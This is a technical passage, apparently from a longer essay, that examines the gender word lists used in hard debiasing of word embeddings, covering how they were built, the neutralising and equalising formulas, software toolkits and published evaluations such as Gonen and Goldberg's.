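Even the F-score is uncertain. Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated it by ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the vocabulary into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. Each part contained only about 22 gendered words, which helps explain the wide range they give, 0.627 ± 0.102. The score may also be too low, because the hand-made list served as the answer key and omitted "patriarch", so the SVM lost points if it classed that word as gendered.

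The test words were all common and in lower case, but the SVM's real task was to sort the entries outside the working vocabulary, which are all rarer or longer, or contain capitals, digits or punctuation. The paper reports no test on these entries, and the SVM could easily have done worse on them.

At five seconds per entry, one person could check all 6,231 additions to the list for mistakes in under nine hours. Finding the gendered words that the SVM missed is much harder, because they are scattered among almost three million others.

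### A replication, and a second published list

In *Replicating 'Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemakers?'*, Ellis, Polanco and colleagues, computer science students at Carleton College, repeated the procedure. They trained an SVM with the same 218 words and ran it on all three million entries. It classified 6,399 as gendered, 88% of which were also on the 2016 list, and left out 749 entries from that list. Both lists contained nonsense, such as "Senate Permanent Subcommittee" in the original and "guh" in the students' version.

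Ellis and colleagues attribute the differences to how the optimisation starts, which would affect words near the boundary. The training data are a more likely cause, because a linear SVM has a single best solution for a given set of examples, and the students used the first 27,000 entries of the embedding instead of the 26,377 filtered ones.

A poster from the same student project gives very different results, with 5,721 gendered entries, only 47% of which were on the 2016 list. It also counts 6,693 entries on the original list, not 6,449. Neither document explains the discrepancy, and one of the runs may contain an error, since the project lasted only one ten-week term. Still, the extended list looks fragile, because two attempts by the same people with the same seed list differed so much in how well they matched the original. The 88% overlap shows that the method can be repeated, not that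 the shared entries are right, since two programs trained on the same labels will tend to make the same mistakes.

When a word's counterpart is missing from the seed list, debiasing can change the word's partner in analogies. In the replication, the best male partner for "heroine" was "hero" before debiasing and "villain" afterwards, and the pair dropped from third place among all analogies to 127th. In the 2016 results, the partner changed from "hero" to "protagonist".

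Anyone who downloads the 2016 code gets neither the original list of 6,449 words nor the students' version. The repository of Bolukbasi and colleagues describes a file of 218 gendered words and a "full" file of 1,441, but no file of 6,449. The three lists are related as follows:

| List | How it came about | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| 218 words | Dictionary search, then selection by hand | Paper and repository |
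| 1,441 words | The 218 words extended by a program, apparently over part of the embedding | Repository |
| 6,449 words | The 218 words extended by an SVM over the full embedding | Described in the paper |

The repository doesn't explain why its full file is so much shorter. According to a comment in Responsibly's source code, the file came from training on a partial embedding. The repository's sample command for creating the file also includes the number 50,000, which is the number of entries from which Bolukbasi and colleagues drew their working vocabulary.

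The difference between the two longer lists affects thousands of vectors. In Responsibly's demonstration on the full Google News embedding, the program neutralises 2,997,983 entries and leaves about 2,000 gendered, so at least 4,400 entries on the paper's list lose their gender. The number would be higher if Responsibly did not also protect the capitalised forms of every word on the shorter list, so that "Mother" and "MOTHER" keep their gender along with "mother".

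Responsibly also adds the words from the defining pairs and equality pairs because, according to a comment in its data code, one defining pair is missing from the 1,441-word list. The missing pair is presumably "Mary" and "John", the only one of the ten defining pairs that isn't among the 218 seed words. Without this addition, the program would use the two names to find the gender direction and then treat them as neutral.

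Responsibly has its own function for extending a seed list. It uses at most 1,000 neutral examples instead of 26,159 and gives the two classes equal weight. Both changes should make the SVM more likely to classify a word as gendered, so the same 218 words can produce a different list.

### Asking people for the words

Asking speakers what a word means is more direct than using a dictionary, which records its editors' judgment. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers when they tested their defining pairs. Their questionnaire asked each worker for at least ten words per category and gave examples, such as "dude" and "menswear" for words that are male by definition. Crowd workers also suggested some of the equality pairs, according to the repository.

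A questionnaire like this works well for finding words that most speakers agree on, but not for building a complete list, because people write down what comes to mind and few will think of "gelding" or "councilwoman". The examples also influence the answers. A worker who has just read that "menswear" is male by definition will probably count more words as male by definition too.

Rating existing words avoids the problem of recall. In the supplement mentioned above, coders rated how well candidate words fitted the concepts of women, men and people. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They rated no word below the midpoint, so the researchers kept every word. If raters reject no words, the final list depends on whoever chose the candidates.

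The occupation list that comes with the 2016 code is better designed than the 218-word list, which only records whether a word is in or out. The occupation list scores each word separately for gender by definition and gender by stereotype, so a word can score high on either or both. Users can also choose their own cut-off for what counts as gendered. Responsibly supplies both the full list and a version with only the neutral occupations. However, the scores cover only occupations. Extending them to the 26,377-word working vocabulary with ten raters per word would take more than 260,000 judgements for each score.

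Another option is to let users choose words while they look at the embedding. *Teaching AI when to care about gender* (2022) describes the Word Embedding Navigator, an interactive tool for finding and neutralising gender bias in an embedding. This approach suits an application with a limited vocabulary, such as a jobs website, where most of the words that matter are known in advance.

### Letting dictionaries decide

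Bartl and Leavy wanted to replace hand-made lists altogether, because such lists go out of date and depend on individual judgement. Their program determines the gender of a noun in four steps:

1. It checks the ending. Words in "-man" and "-boy" count as masculine and words in "-woman" and "-girl" as feminine, with exceptions for words like "human".
2. For other words, it takes the first four definitions from each of three dictionaries (WordNet, Merriam-Webster and Dictionary.com) and keeps the first 20 words of each definition.
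3. It counts the masculine and feminine terms in those definitions, using five pairs such as "woman" and "man". The more frequent gender wins, and a tie means neutral.
4. It takes a majority vote among the dictionaries.

The ending rule catches words like "businessman", and it would also have put "policeman" on the 2016 list.

Bartl and Leavy tested the program on a reference list of 134 nouns with a clear lexical gender and on 515 nouns from Wikipedia articles. The last row of the table is a baseline calculated from the number of neutral nouns in each set.

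| Source of definitions | Reference list | Wikipedia nouns |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 83% | 63% |
| Merriam-Webster | 77% | 82% |
| Dictionary.com | 87% | 61% |
| All three | 87% | 84% |
| No dictionary, every noun called neutral | 21% | 60% |

The 87% is somewhat inflated because Bartl and Leavy used the same reference list to choose the program's settings, such as the number of definitions, so the 84% is the better guide. But the Wikipedia nouns included only words that at least one of the dictionaries had marked as gendered, so a gendered word that all three missed could not count against the program.

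On the Wikipedia nouns, WordNet alone scored only three percentage points higher than labeling every noun neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues used WordNet differently in 2016, with only one definition per word and a manual check afterwards, so the figure doesn't measure the quality of their list. It does suggest that the manual check contributed more to that quality than the WordNet search did.

The combined program still classed "nurse", "soprano" and "menopause" as feminine and "crew" as masculine. "Nurse" is the most serious of these errors, because words on the list are exempt from debiasing and "nurse" would keep its stereotyped association with women. A person would spot that mistake at once, and would also see that "widow" is feminine. The method makes "widow" neutral because WordNet's definition, "a woman whose husband is dead", contains one feminine and one masculine term, which cancel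 out.

Dictionaries also leave out some words. Of 12,643 nouns in the Wikipedia articles, the program couldn't find 850 in any dictionary. The share would be far higher for the Google News embedding because it includes names and phrases. Dictionaries can therefore improve a seed list but can't replace the SVM.

Part of the trouble is that WordNet lacks many gender links. It arranges words in groups of synonyms and links each group to a more general one, so that "actress" sits under "actor". In principle, a program could use such links to look up a word's gender without searching definitions. But the original WordNet linked only 248 groups of words for people's roles to "male" or "female". McCrae and colleagues set out to correct this in Open English Wordnet, a successor that volunteers can edit. They found 395 other groups that had gendered definitions or members but no such link.

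"Policeman" used to share a group with "police officer", and "policewoman" was listed under that group as a special case. McCrae and colleagues gave "policeman" its own group and linked it to "man". Similar changes elsewhere brought the number of new groups to 317 and the number with a marked gender to 1,186. They also found 181 places where definitions used male pronouns for people of either gender, and two that used female pronouns. They replaced the generic "he" in definitions such as the one for a researcher, a scientist "who devotes himself to doing research". The 2016 search didn't look for pronouns, so these uses wouldn't have affected it, but they could cause errors in a program that did.

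Someone repeating the 2016 procedure today should start from this edition, because it would supply many more candidate words that describe people and its gender links are easier to search than definitions. The work would still require judgement. McCrae and colleagues decided to treat words ending in "-er" or "-or", such as "actor", as neutral by default. Of the 1,092 words they collected with endings such as "-man" and "-woman", only 556 were gendered, and the rest included words like "German". They acknowledge that their edition still treats gender as having only two values.

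### Asking a language model for the words

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, had language models propose the words and a person check them. They wanted lists for measuring how often a text mentions women and men, and for swapping gendered words to balance the text. They first set six criteria: a word should refer to a group or its members, be correctly spelled, belong to only one group, not be merely associated with a group, not be a compound such as "male developer", and not be a name.

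They put these criteria into the prompt, along with good and bad examples, and asked each model 15 times for 300 words per gender. After removing duplicates, they had 1,154 female and 1,358 male words from GPT-4.1, and 589 female and 426 male words from Llama 3.3-70B. To see how much the models had missed, they compared the results with an older list of 222 word pairs, which they had cut to 171 by applying their criteria. GPT-4.1 had produced about 80% of the female words on that list and 84% of the male ones, while Llama had produced just over half.

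Next they dropped words that never occurred in their text collection, selected the most frequent pairs and gave the resulting 324 to one of the researchers, who kept only 142. The researcher rejected "manager" as ambiguous, since it covers women, and "manageress" as archaic. The models had thus found most of the right words but also many wrong ones, even though they had been given the criteria. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. But whether "manager" is male depends on the criterion and on current usage, and a better model can't settle which criterion to use.

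The check had its own weakness. A single person made the decisions, so the researchers couldn't measure how often people would disagree.

The six criteria are stricter than anything in the 2016 paper, and many of the 218 words would fail them. "Beard", "viagra" and "dowry" don't refer to women or men as groups, and "teenage girl" is a compound. The stricter criteria are an improvement for anyone worried about words like "feminism". But a list for counting words can be short, because a few common words account for most mentions. In the text that Görge and colleagues studied, the measured imbalance between women and men hardly changed once a list had about 30 words per gender. Hard debiasing needs a longer list because it removes the gender component from every word not on it, including rare ones like "councilwoman". The 142 pairs would make a good seed list for hard debiasing, but they are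 too few to be the final list.

For hard debiasing, the most useful part of this method is that the researchers wrote down the criteria before anyone saw a candidate word, then gave reasons for the words they rejected. If the 218 words had been chosen this way, readers could see why "baritone" is on the list and "soprano" isn't.

### The lists that current software supplies

Most people who use a gender word list take the one that comes with their software, and the 2016 lists are still in circulation.

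| Software | What it does | What it supplies from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibly | Measures and removes bias in embeddings | The 218-word and 1,441-word lists, both sets of pairs and the occupations |
| WEFE | Measures and reduces bias in embeddings | A function that downloads the 2016 word sets, including the 1,441-word list |
| LangFair | Tests the output of language models for bias | Gender words and occupations credited to the 2016 paper |

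Responsibly applies its lists by default, so a user can debias an embedding without seeing that "deer" is protected and "hero" is not. WEFE's description of its download function is a single sentence that mentions gender terms and "related word sets". The WEFE source code contains the file names but no explanation of how the words were chosen. LangFair took its lists from HELM, Stanford's collection of tests for language models, so the lists have passed through at least two projects since 2016.

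Some later methods come with their own lists. For example, the repository of *GN-GloVe*, a method that trains new embeddings, includes its seed words. But for hard debiasing, the 1,441-word file remains the obvious default. It is the least documented of the three lists. The paper prints the 218 words in full and explains how the 6,449 were produced, but it doesn't mention a list of 1,441. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise using a list that fits the application. Someone who wants such a list should start from the 218 words, which one person can read and correct in a few minutes, and then extend the corrected list again.

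## Applying the list to the vectors

Hard debiasing first neutralises every word that isn't on the gender-definitional list. It then equalises the equality pairs so that the two words in each pair differ only in gender. Both steps take a few lines of arithmetic, and neither checks whether the lists are right.

### The two formulas

Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote their formulas for any number of gender directions, but they used only one, g. The gender component of a word vector w is then

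w_B = (w · g) g

The dot product w · g is the word's position along the gender direction, and multiplying it by g turns that number back into a vector. Neutralising subtracts this vector and rescales what is left:

w′ = (w − w_B) / ‖w − w_B‖

The new vector is at right angles to g, so w′ · g = 0. The division brings its length back to 1, which stretches the other components by about 0.3% for a word at 0.08 on the gender direction.

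To equalise a pair x and y, the program averages the two vectors and removes the gender component from the average:

μ = (x + y) / 2

ν = μ − μ_B

Both words get ν as their new non-gender part. The program then adds gender back in equal and opposite amounts:

x′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (x_B − μ_B) / ‖x_B − μ_B‖

The formula for y′ is the same, with y_B in place of x_B. The fraction equals g for one word and −g for the other, depending on which side of the pair's midpoint each word started on. The square root, s, is the size of the gender component needed to bring each vector's length to 1. The pair therefore becomes ν + sg and ν − sg.

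A neutralised word w is now exactly as close to x′ as to y′, because the two differ only by 2sg:

w · x′ − w · y′ = 2s (w · g) = 0

This guarantee holds only for words that the program has neutralised and pairs that it has equalised. WEFE's *Bias Mitigation (Debias)* guide lists all 52 pairs in the equality file. "Widow" and "widower" are both on the gender-definitional list but aren't an equality pair, so "nurse" can still be closer to one than to the other.

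### A worked example

Suppose that vectors have three numbers instead of 300 and that the first is the gender component, with female words negative. (Which end is negative is arbitrary.)

| Word | Original vector | After hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| grandmother | (−0.5, 0.7, 0.51) | (−0.415, 0.75, 0.515) |
| grandfather | (0.3, 0.8, 0.52) | (0.415, 0.75, 0.515) |
| babysit | (−0.4, 0.9, 0.17) | (0, 0.983, 0.186) |

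Neutralising "babysit" sets its first number to 0 and divides the other two by 0.916, the length of what remains. For the grandparents, ν is (0, 0.75, 0.515), which has a squared length of 0.828, so the gender component is s = √(1 − 0.828) = 0.415.

| Stage | babysit–grandmother | babysit–grandfather |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| "Babysit" neutralised, pair not equalised | 0.78 | 0.88 |
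| "Babysit" neutralised, pair equalised | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| "Babysit" listed by mistake, pair equalised | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Neutralising alone moves "babysit" too far, leaving it closer to "grandfather", because the vectors for "grandmother" and "grandfather" also differ in their second and third numbers. Equalising removes those differences.

The last row shows the effect of putting "babysit" on the gender-definitional list. The program leaves its vector unchanged but still equalises the grandparent words, and the gap grows from 0.23 to 0.33. A wrong entry can therefore make a word more stereotyped than it was before debiasing.

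Most of the growth comes from the second and third numbers, which had favoured "grandfather" and partly offset the gender component. If they had favoured "grandmother" instead, equalising would have narrowed the gap. But equalising also usually pushes the two words of a pair further apart along the gender direction, an effect that is small in this example but large in real vectors.

### What happens to real pairs

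The positions below come from Responsibly's run on the Google News embedding, where female words are positive.

| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| she, he | 0.469, −0.362 | 0.443, −0.443 |
| grandmother, grandfather | 0.215, −0.167 | 0.366, −0.366 |
| queen, king | 0.349, −0.147 | 0.430, −0.430 |
| female, male | 0.283, 0.084 | 0.337, −0.337 |
| granny, fella | 0.224, −0.139 | 0.501, −0.501 |
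| husbands, wives | 0.265, 0.079 | 0.402, −0.402 |

The distance between "grandmother" and "grandfather" almost doubles, from 0.38 to 0.73. The average of two different unit vectors is shorter than 1, and the program makes up the missing length entirely along the gender direction. The less two words have in common apart from gender, the more gendered they become, so "granny" and "fella" end up further along that direction than "she" and "he".

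For a word that the program hasn't neutralised, the gap between its similarities to the two words in a pair is now 2s times its gender component. If "babysit" were on the list for the real embedding, the part of its gap due to the gender direction would also almost double.

The row for "female" and "male" shows why the formula subtracts the midpoint. Both words start on the female side. Without the subtraction, the program would scale both to the same positive number and give them identical vectors. The analogy "father is to male as mother is to female" would then be lost.

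The same subtraction goes wrong for "husbands" and "wives". "Husbands" starts further towards the female end than "wives", probably because news articles mention husbands mostly when writing about women. The program only checks which word of the pair is closer to that end, so it moves "husbands" firmly to the female side and "wives" to the male side. "Ex-boyfriend" and "ex-girlfriend" swap sides in the same way. Bolukbasi and colleagues' results include "she is to husbands as he is to wives", which seven of ten crowd workers accepted as appropriate. It reasonably describes whom people marry, but a user who wants "wives" to be a female word now has a vector that places it with "he".

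### Neutral words on the list

The published lists do contain wrong entries like the hypothetical "babysit". "Teenager" is on the 1,441-word list because the classifier labelled it as gendered, so it keeps its gender component in Responsibly's debiased embedding. The same list includes "socialite", one of the five most female occupations in the original embedding, so debiasing leaves that stereotype in place.

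Some errors are unrelated to stereotypes. The longer list includes "Bulls", "Colts" and "Lions", which mostly refer to sports teams in American news. After debiasing, Responsibly's program generates the analogy "she is to Cavaliers as he is to Bulls", because "Bulls" kept a male component that "Cavaliers", another basketball team, lost.

### Gendered words missing from the list

The opposite error, leaving a gendered word off the list, removes part of the word's meaning. In Responsibly's run, "serviceman" ends up at exactly zero on the gender direction, along with "librarian". With the 218-word list, the same happens to "waiter" and "actor", while "waitress" and "actress" stay female.

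After that, "waiter" is as close to "she" as to "he", while "waitress" still leans towards "she", so the masculine word has become the general term and the feminine word the special case. This matches current usage for "actor" but not for "serviceman". A program that uses the vectors to tell servicemen from servicewomen has lost the gender information for "serviceman".

Analogy tests do not reveal this error. All ten crowd workers approved of "she is to waitress as he is to waiter" after debiasing, because the difference between the two word vectors still points towards "she", even though the gender component comes from "waitress" alone.

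An equality pair can repair the omission without changing the gender-definitional list. If someone adds "waitress" and "waiter" as a pair, the program first neutralises "waiter", which leaves it on the male side of the pair's midpoint, so equalising makes it male again. The repair fails if both words are missing from the list, because neutralising then sets both gender components to zero and the equalising formula divides zero by zero. The Responsibly toolkit avoids this by protecting every word in an equality pair from neutralising.

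### Listing the words to neutralise instead

A user who worries about omissions can list the words to neutralise instead of the words to exempt. WEFE supports both approaches. Its optional "ignore" setting takes the gender-definitional list. According to the guide, leaving it out can remove the gender from "she" and "he". The "target" setting takes the words to neutralise and leaves the rest of the vocabulary unchanged, apart from the equality pairs.

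WEFE demonstrates both on a small version of the Google News embedding. A test of how differently male and female terms relate to career and family words gives 0.463 for the original vectors. The score falls to 0.047 if the program neutralises the 13,013 words outside the gender-definitional list. It falls to the same 0.047 if the program neutralises only 16 words, such as "salary" and "wedding", because those 16 are all the career and family words in the test. Someone who knows which words an application depends on can therefore get the same effect there without deciding whether "beard" or "diva" is gendered by definition.

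With the same 16 targets, the score on a second test, which compares how male and female names associate with pleasant and unpleasant words, rises slightly from 0.074 to 0.080. WEFE attributes the rise to equalising. But none of the words in that test is in an equality pair, so the more likely cause is "family", which is both one of the targets and one of the pleasant words.

### What equalising costs

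Equalising removes every difference between two words' vectors except gender, including differences that matter. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' example, a language model should assign "to grandfather a regulation" (to exempt existing cases from a new rule) a higher probability than "to grandmother a regulation". After equalising, the vectors no longer contain the difference it needs to do this.

Some of the other pairs are more harmful. "Ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer" are an equality pair, so any neutralised word, such as the name of a drug or a test, becomes equally close to both. That would be a serious loss in a medical search engine. "Nun" and "Catholic priest" are also a pair, though a nun isn't a female priest. So are "granny" and "fella", which differ in age as well as gender.

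The equality pairs are therefore a second list that needs checking, against a stricter standard than the gender-definitional list. Two words belong together as an equality pair only if gender is the only difference between them worth keeping. "Grandmother" and "grandfather" just about meet that standard in ordinary news text, but the two cancers don't.

### Soft debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues also offer a gentler method, soft debiasing, for users who want to keep such distinctions. Instead of treating words one at a time, it looks for a single matrix T to apply to all the vectors. The program chooses the T that minimises

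‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(Tg)‖²

W contains the vectors of all words as columns, and N contains those of the neutral words. WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of word vectors, so the first term measures how much T changes the similarities in the embedding. The second term measures how much gender remains in the neutral words. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

A large λ removes the gender component from all neutral words, as neutralising does. But T also applies to the words on the gender-definitional list. Because the neutral words point in so many directions, the second term can reach zero only if T shrinks the gender direction to nothing, which removes the gender component from "queen" as well as "nurse". Soft debiasing therefore can't fully neutralise some words while fully sparing others, as the list was meant to allow.

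The 2016 paper set λ to 0.2, and soft debiasing removed fewer stereotyped analogies than hard debiasing did. One likely reason is that the first term adds up changes over almost 700 million word pairs and the second over only 26,159 neutral words, so a weight of 0.2 strongly favours leaving the vectors as they are.

Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, found the reverse. They used the same λ on vectors trained on Reddit posts, and their gender score rose from 0.623 to 0.700 with hard debiasing and to 0.747 with soft debiasing. Scores closer to 1 are supposed to mean less bias.

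Their score is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between gendered words and words that shouldn't be associated with them. It doesn't compare the female words with the male ones. In the worked example, hard debiasing reduces the average distance from "babysit" to the two grandparents from 0.20 to 0.17, which would count as more bias even though "babysit" is now equally far from both. The score is therefore poor evidence that soft debiasing works better.

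### The 2016 evaluation

Besides the 150 she–he analogies from the debiased embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues had crowd workers judge 150 from the original one. The program that generated them looked for pairs of words x and y whose difference points in nearly the same direction as she − he, and gave each pair the score

cos(she − he, x − y)

The analogy search considered only pairs of words whose vectors were at most 1 apart, so that the two words were related in meaning. Ten workers judged whether each pair's analogy made sense and, separately, whether it reflected a gender stereotype.

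Hard debiasing reduced the number of stereotyped analogies from 29 (19%) to 9 (6%), while the number of appropriate ones stayed at about 72. The paper describes the 29 as pairs that at least five workers called stereotyped, but in its table of votes, 29 is the count for six or more workers. With a threshold of five, the number falls from 38 to 13, so the conclusion is the same.

The counts also depend on the generator's settings. Nissim and colleagues used the 2016 formula to find the female counterpart of "doctor", with "man" and "woman" as the starting pair, and varied the maximum distance. With the 50,000 most frequent entries, the result was "doctors" at 0.8, "nurse" at 0.9 and "midwife" at 1.0. With 100,000 entries, it was "gynecologist" at every distance they tried. The settings were the same before and after debiasing, so they don't explain the fall, but other settings would have produced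 different pairs to judge.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked that debiasing hadn't damaged the embedding. The first two tests below compare the similarity of word vectors with human ratings, and the third uses ordinary analogies.

| Test | Original | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG (similarity) | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| WS (similarity) | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| MSR (analogies) | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

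Responsibly's run on the full embedding shows equally small changes, such as a drop from 74.0% to 73.7% on a standard set of analogies. Manzini and colleagues found that hard-debiased vectors made part-of-speech labelling about one percentage point worse and improved results on two other language tasks by less than half a point.

These results show that debiasing does little general harm, as one would expect from removing one direction out of 300. They are not evidence that the list is right, because wrongly neutralising "waiter" or "serviceman" would hardly change the scores on a test made up mostly of other words.

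### Why the nine remaining analogies all contain a listed word

These are the nine pairs that at least six workers still called stereotyped after hard debiasing.

| Analogy to she–he | Votes for "stereotyped" | Word on the 218-word list |
|---|---|---|
| hostess–bartender | 8 | hostess |
| ballerina–dancer | 7 | ballerina |
| colts–mares | 7 | colts |
| ma–na (probably "pa") | 7 | ma |
| salesperson–salesman | 7 | salesman |
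| diva–superstar | 7 | diva |
| witches–vampires | 7 | witches |
| hair salon–barbershop | 6 | barbershop |
| maid–housekeeper | 6 | maid |

Two lines of algebra prove that two neutralised words can't form a she–he analogy. "She" and "he" are an equality pair, so after debiasing their difference is 2sg, which points exactly along the gender direction. If x and y are both neutralised words, then

(she − he) · (x − y) = 2s (g · x − g · y) = 2s (0 − 0) = 0

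After debiasing, a pair with no listed word scores zero, whatever the words mean, so "nurse" and "surgeon" score the same as "table" and "chair". Only a pair with at least one listed word can have a positive score, and all 150 analogies in the 2016 results after debiasing contain a listed word.

Such pairs run out sooner in Responsibly's run because its program uses each word only once on each side. By the 120th analogy, the score has fallen to 0.00000004, which is rounding error, and the pairs are arbitrary, such as "evaluate" and "monitor". Direct bias, the average gender component of neutral occupations, falls from 0.073 to about 0.000000001. This is also rounding error, because the method sets those components to zero. Measuring them afterwards only confirms that the program ran correctly.

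The drop from 29 pairs to 9 follows partly from the 218-word list. Only five of the original 29 contain a listed word, so the other 24, including "nurse"–"surgeon", had to disappear. Of the five, "diva"–"superstar" and "salesperson"–"salesman" stayed, with seven votes each before and after. The listed words in the other three got new partners that fewer workers objected to. "Housewife", for example, was paired with "shopkeeper" (nine votes) before and "homemaker" (two) after.

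The remaining seven stereotyped pairs were not among the first 150 analogies. They moved up the ranking because pairs of neutral words had dropped out.

Taking the listed words in the table off the list would make all nine pairs disappear. This is arguably the right choice for "barbershop" and "diva", but removing "salesman" would be a mistake, since the word does mean a man. Workers presumably objected to the idea that the female counterpart of a salesman is a salesperson. "Colts"–"mares" is hardly a stereotype either, and six of the ten workers also called it appropriate. The nine "stereotyped" verdicts thus reflect a mix of wrongly listed words, correctly listed words and noise in the ratings, and none of them measures how much stereotype is left among the neutralised words.

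### Checking known analogies

In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) call the 2016 evaluation unorthodox because it generates new analogies instead of checking what happens to known ones. They took appropriate and stereotyped analogies from the 2016 paper and measured how many remained after debiasing an embedding trained on Wikipedia, counting only strongly gendered analogies. They used the same projection with two ways of choosing which words to exempt.

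| Words to spare | Appropriate analogies kept | Stereotyped analogies kept |
|---|---|---|
| The published 2016 list | 16.5% | 80.0% |
| Their own automatic choice | 94.9% | 36.7% |

They conclude that the 2016 list does the opposite of what its makers intended, and that choosing the right words matters as much as the debiasing itself.

The figures for the 2016 list are hard to believe, though. A stereotyped analogy can survive neutralising only if it contains a listed word, and five of the 29 in the 2016 results (17%) do. Appropriate pairs such as "queen" and "king" are mostly on the list, so neutralising should leave them unchanged. The reported percentages are close to what neutralising the listed words and leaving all the others unchanged would produce. A programming error could explain this, but that is only a guess, since Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the procedure correctly.

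They also wrongly say that the list lacks "godfather", which is on both the 218-word and the 1,441-word list. They are right about "wolf cub" and "Au Lait", two of the longer list's stranger entries. Their test is still better designed than the 2016 one, because it can reveal missing words as well as wrongly included ones. Someone should repeat it with a corrected list.

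## Testing whether gender associations survive among neighbouring words

Hard debiasing places "nurse" equally far from "she" and "he", but leaves it close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", other jobs that people associate with women. Anyone who knows which words were closer to "she" than to "he" in the original embedding can therefore guess that "nurse" was too, based on its neighbours. A perfect list of gender-definitional words would not prevent this, because neutralising a word removes only a small part of what it shares with its neighbours.

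### Why the neighbours stay

The similarity of two unit vectors is their dot product, which splits into two parts:

w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + w⊥ · v⊥

Here w⊥ is w minus its gender component. The first term of the sum is the similarity due to the gender direction, and the second is the rest of the similarity. Neutralising both words removes the first term and slightly enlarges the second, because it rescales the vectors to length 1.

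Suppose that "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a gender component of 0.2 and that their similarity is 0.50. The gender components contribute 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to that similarity, so removing them leaves 0.46. Stretching the vectors back to unit length divides this by 0.96, which makes the new similarity 0.48. For two words with components of 0.08, the average size for occupations in the Google News embedding, the similarity would fall from 0.50 to 0.497.

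After the gender direction is removed, the rest of a word's vector can still correlate with gender. Nurses and receptionists often work in the same building and deal with the public, and most of them are women, so newspapers have several reasons to write about them in similar ways. Word2vec spreads these similarities over 300 numbers, while the gender direction covers only what the defining pairs have in common.

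Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, removing the directions defined by a set of word pairs is equivalent to training on text with no bias between the two words of each pair. But this result covers only the pairs in the set. A word debiased with "man" and "woman" may still be closer to "policewoman" than to "policeman", because the differences within the two pairs need not be parallel. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this may be why words still cluster by gender after debiasing.

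### Gonen and Goldberg's tests

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested the hard-debiased Google News vectors and GN-GloVe, an embedding trained to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector so that users can drop that number. For each embedding, they measured how far every word leaned towards "he" or "she" in a version without debiasing, then tried to recover this original bias from the debiased vectors.

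Most of the tests used common lower-case words, excluding the gendered words each project had listed. This left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe.

| Test | Google News, original | Hard-debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering of the 1,000 most biased words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation of neighbour-based with original bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
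| The same correlation for occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier's accuracy on 4,000 unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The clustering test used the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most towards "she". K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divided the 1,000 debiased vectors into two groups without any information about gender. It picks two starting points, assigns each word to the nearer one, moves each point to the average of its words, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

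The groups have no labels, so the tester tries both ways of labelling them "male" and "female" and keeps the better score. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) writes this as max(a, 1 − a), where a is the accuracy with one labelling. A score near 50% would mean the groups are unrelated to gender. After hard debiasing, 925 of the 1,000 words were in the right group, compared with 999 before.

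Neighbour-based bias is the share of a word's nearest neighbours in the debiased embedding that leaned male in the original embedding. According to *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (Kenna, 2021), the test uses the 100 nearest neighbours. Their lean has to be measured in the original embedding because every neutralised word has a lean of zero after debiasing.

Gonen and Goldberg then correlated this share with each word's original bias. The square of that correlation is the proportion of the variation in original bias that the share accounts for. It was 55% in the original embedding and 47% after hard debiasing. Hard debiasing weakened the pattern more for occupations, where the proportion fell from 56% to 37%.

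Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 most biased words, half male-biased and half female-biased, trained an SVM on 1,000 of them with gender labels, and tested it on the other 4,000. Unlike the SVM that extended the 2016 list, this one could draw a curved boundary. It misclassified about 70 words before hard debiasing and about 445 after. Gender information therefore remains in the vectors, but a classifier trained on 1,000 labelled examples can find even a faint pattern. The clustering result is more striking because k-means had no labelled examples, yet its main division of the words largely matched their original gender lean.

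### Associations with names

The fifth test measures whether female names are closer to one set of words and male names to another. It uses the Word Embedding Association Test, a common measure of bias that several critics have since questioned. For each word w, a program calculates the average cosine with the male names A minus the average cosine with the female names B:

s(w, A, B) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

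It adds up these values for eight career words, such as "salary", and subtracts the total for eight family words, such as "wedding". Then it repeats the calculation for other ways of dividing the 16 words into two sets of eight. The p-value is the share of these divisions that give a larger difference than the original career and family sets.

| Sets compared | p-value, hard debiasing | p-value, GN-GloVe |
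|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0 | 0.00008 |
| Mathematics and arts | 0.00016 | 0.00031 |
| Science and arts | 0.0467 | 0.0064 |

There are 12,870 ways to divide 16 words into two equal sets, and the reported p-values correspond to whole numbers of these divisions. The zero means that no other division gave a larger difference than the real one, and 0.00016 means that two did. The science result for hard debiasing is much weaker, because about 600 divisions gave a larger difference. It would not be significant under a standard correction for three tests.

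Gonen and Goldberg used names because hard debiasing already handles words like "girl" and "brother". Names are mostly missing from the gender-definitional list, so the program neutralises them like any other word. In Responsibly's run, "Susan" and "David" no longer differ along the gender direction. But "Susan" still resembles other women's names in other ways, and these similarities were enough to link female names to family words.

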